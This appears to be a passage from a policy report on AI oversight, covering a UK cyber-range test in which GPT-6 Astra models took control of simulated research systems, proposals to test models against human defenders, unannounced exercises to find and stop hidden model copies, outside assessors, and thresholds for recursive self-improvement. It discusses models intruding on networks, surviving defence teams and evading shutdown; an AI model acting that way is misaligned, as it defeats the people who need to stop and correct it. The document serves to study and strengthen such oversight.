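Security tests have advanced but still omit parts of a real defence. In Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the research systems in every completed run, although the institute had not planted a route for them to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the network had automated protection on its machines but no security team, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

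Testers could gather that evidence by running the same attack with and without a security team and comparing how far the model got. They could also vary the team's head start or delay. If the defenders always won when they began within a day and always lost when they began after a week, the critical delay would lie between the two, and testers could compare it with how long real organisations take to notice an intruder. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost 168 dollars, so a hundred runs at that price would cost about 17,000 dollars in computing. Skilled human defenders would cost more, although AI could do some of their work.

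Testers could also check whether a model's chances fall steeply as the defence gets stronger. If the copies survived just as long against a security team twice the size, that would be much more worrying than a high score on RepliBench.

### Shutdown exercises

OpenAI needed nine days in July to stop all the models involved. A company could practise this before an emergency. In an unannounced exercise, staff would try to stop every running copy of a chosen model, including a few that a separate team had hidden. The company would record how long it took to list the copies, how long it took to stop them and how many it missed. To avoid cutting off customers, it could begin with models that only its own staff use.

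Someone also needs clear authority to give the order. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* notes that financial regulation has long required firms to name supervisors for the automated systems they deploy, and suggests this as a model for AI. In an exercise, failing to reach the supervisor would be as important a finding as missing a copy.

Exercises across several countries would be harder to arrange but would test the unstoppability clause more directly. Cloud companies and governments could practise tracing an imaginary model from one provider to another and see where a missing contact or legal power delayed them. Knowing where the chips are would make the tracing easier. IFP recommends building a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify, and developing ways for US intelligence agencies to monitor AI computing.

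A different exercise could measure dependence on AI, which no existing threshold covers. A hospital, bank or port could work without AI for a day and record what it could no longer do. If the list grew longer every year, people would be losing their ability to stop AI without unacceptable harm, even if the models had not changed. A one-day test would miss some dependence, because a hospital can postpone some work for a day but not for a month.

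### Outside assessors

Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that companies should not decide alone what is safe enough, because the risks fall on everyone. They want government, universities and civil society to help set and oversee the thresholds.

The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.2 shows why a company's own judgement may not settle whether its model has crossed a threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic could not be confident, so soon after METR's report, that Mythos 5.2 was below the company's research threshold. METR's estimate included a newer internal model, but he considers the two models reasonably close in ability. Nobody outside Anthropic has the authority to decide who is right.

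Companies also decide who gets access to their models. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without giving it to the institute to test. Even an assessor with good access may be unable to share what it learns, as METR found at Anthropic. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also describes METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors.

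A better arrangement would give an assessor a legal right to test the models, including ones a company uses only internally, and to publish whether each threshold has been crossed. The company could keep its methods secret, but it could not end the arrangement when the results became inconvenient. Some conflicts of interest would remain, since assessors often hire from the companies they assess and may hope to work for them later.

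### Where to draw the line on self-improvement

Assessors need a clear threshold, but there is no agreed one for recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, has started a project to develop thresholds and procedures for responding when they are crossed. According to its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, there is no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause in development. The institute expects self-improvement to emerge gradually, through improvements in models, tools and the software that connects agents, so a threshold that requires one dramatic breakthrough may never be crossed.

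*Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the institute's Krystal Jackson, considers how to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model can be more or less dangerous depending on what its developer lets it do. People have more room to intervene when a model proposes experiments for a person to approve than when it can start training its successor overnight.

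*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) sorts the relevant activities into a taxonomy and proposes policies meant to work whether progress is fast or slow. It also identifies information that nobody reports systematically: how much of AI research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, and how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas. Regular figures on these would make it easier to check a claim that AI had or had not doubled progress.

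Sarma and colleagues add that no publicly known system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. A system starting to do either would be easier to recognise than a fivefold acceleration. A regulator could also set different requirements for different stages, such as monthly reports once AI directs most of a company's experiments and an outside review before AI may choose which experiments matter. Before letting a system design and train a successor without human approval, the company might have to show in an unannounced exercise that it can find and stop every copy of that system. A research threshold would then depend partly on people's ability to intervene, which current thresholds do not measure.
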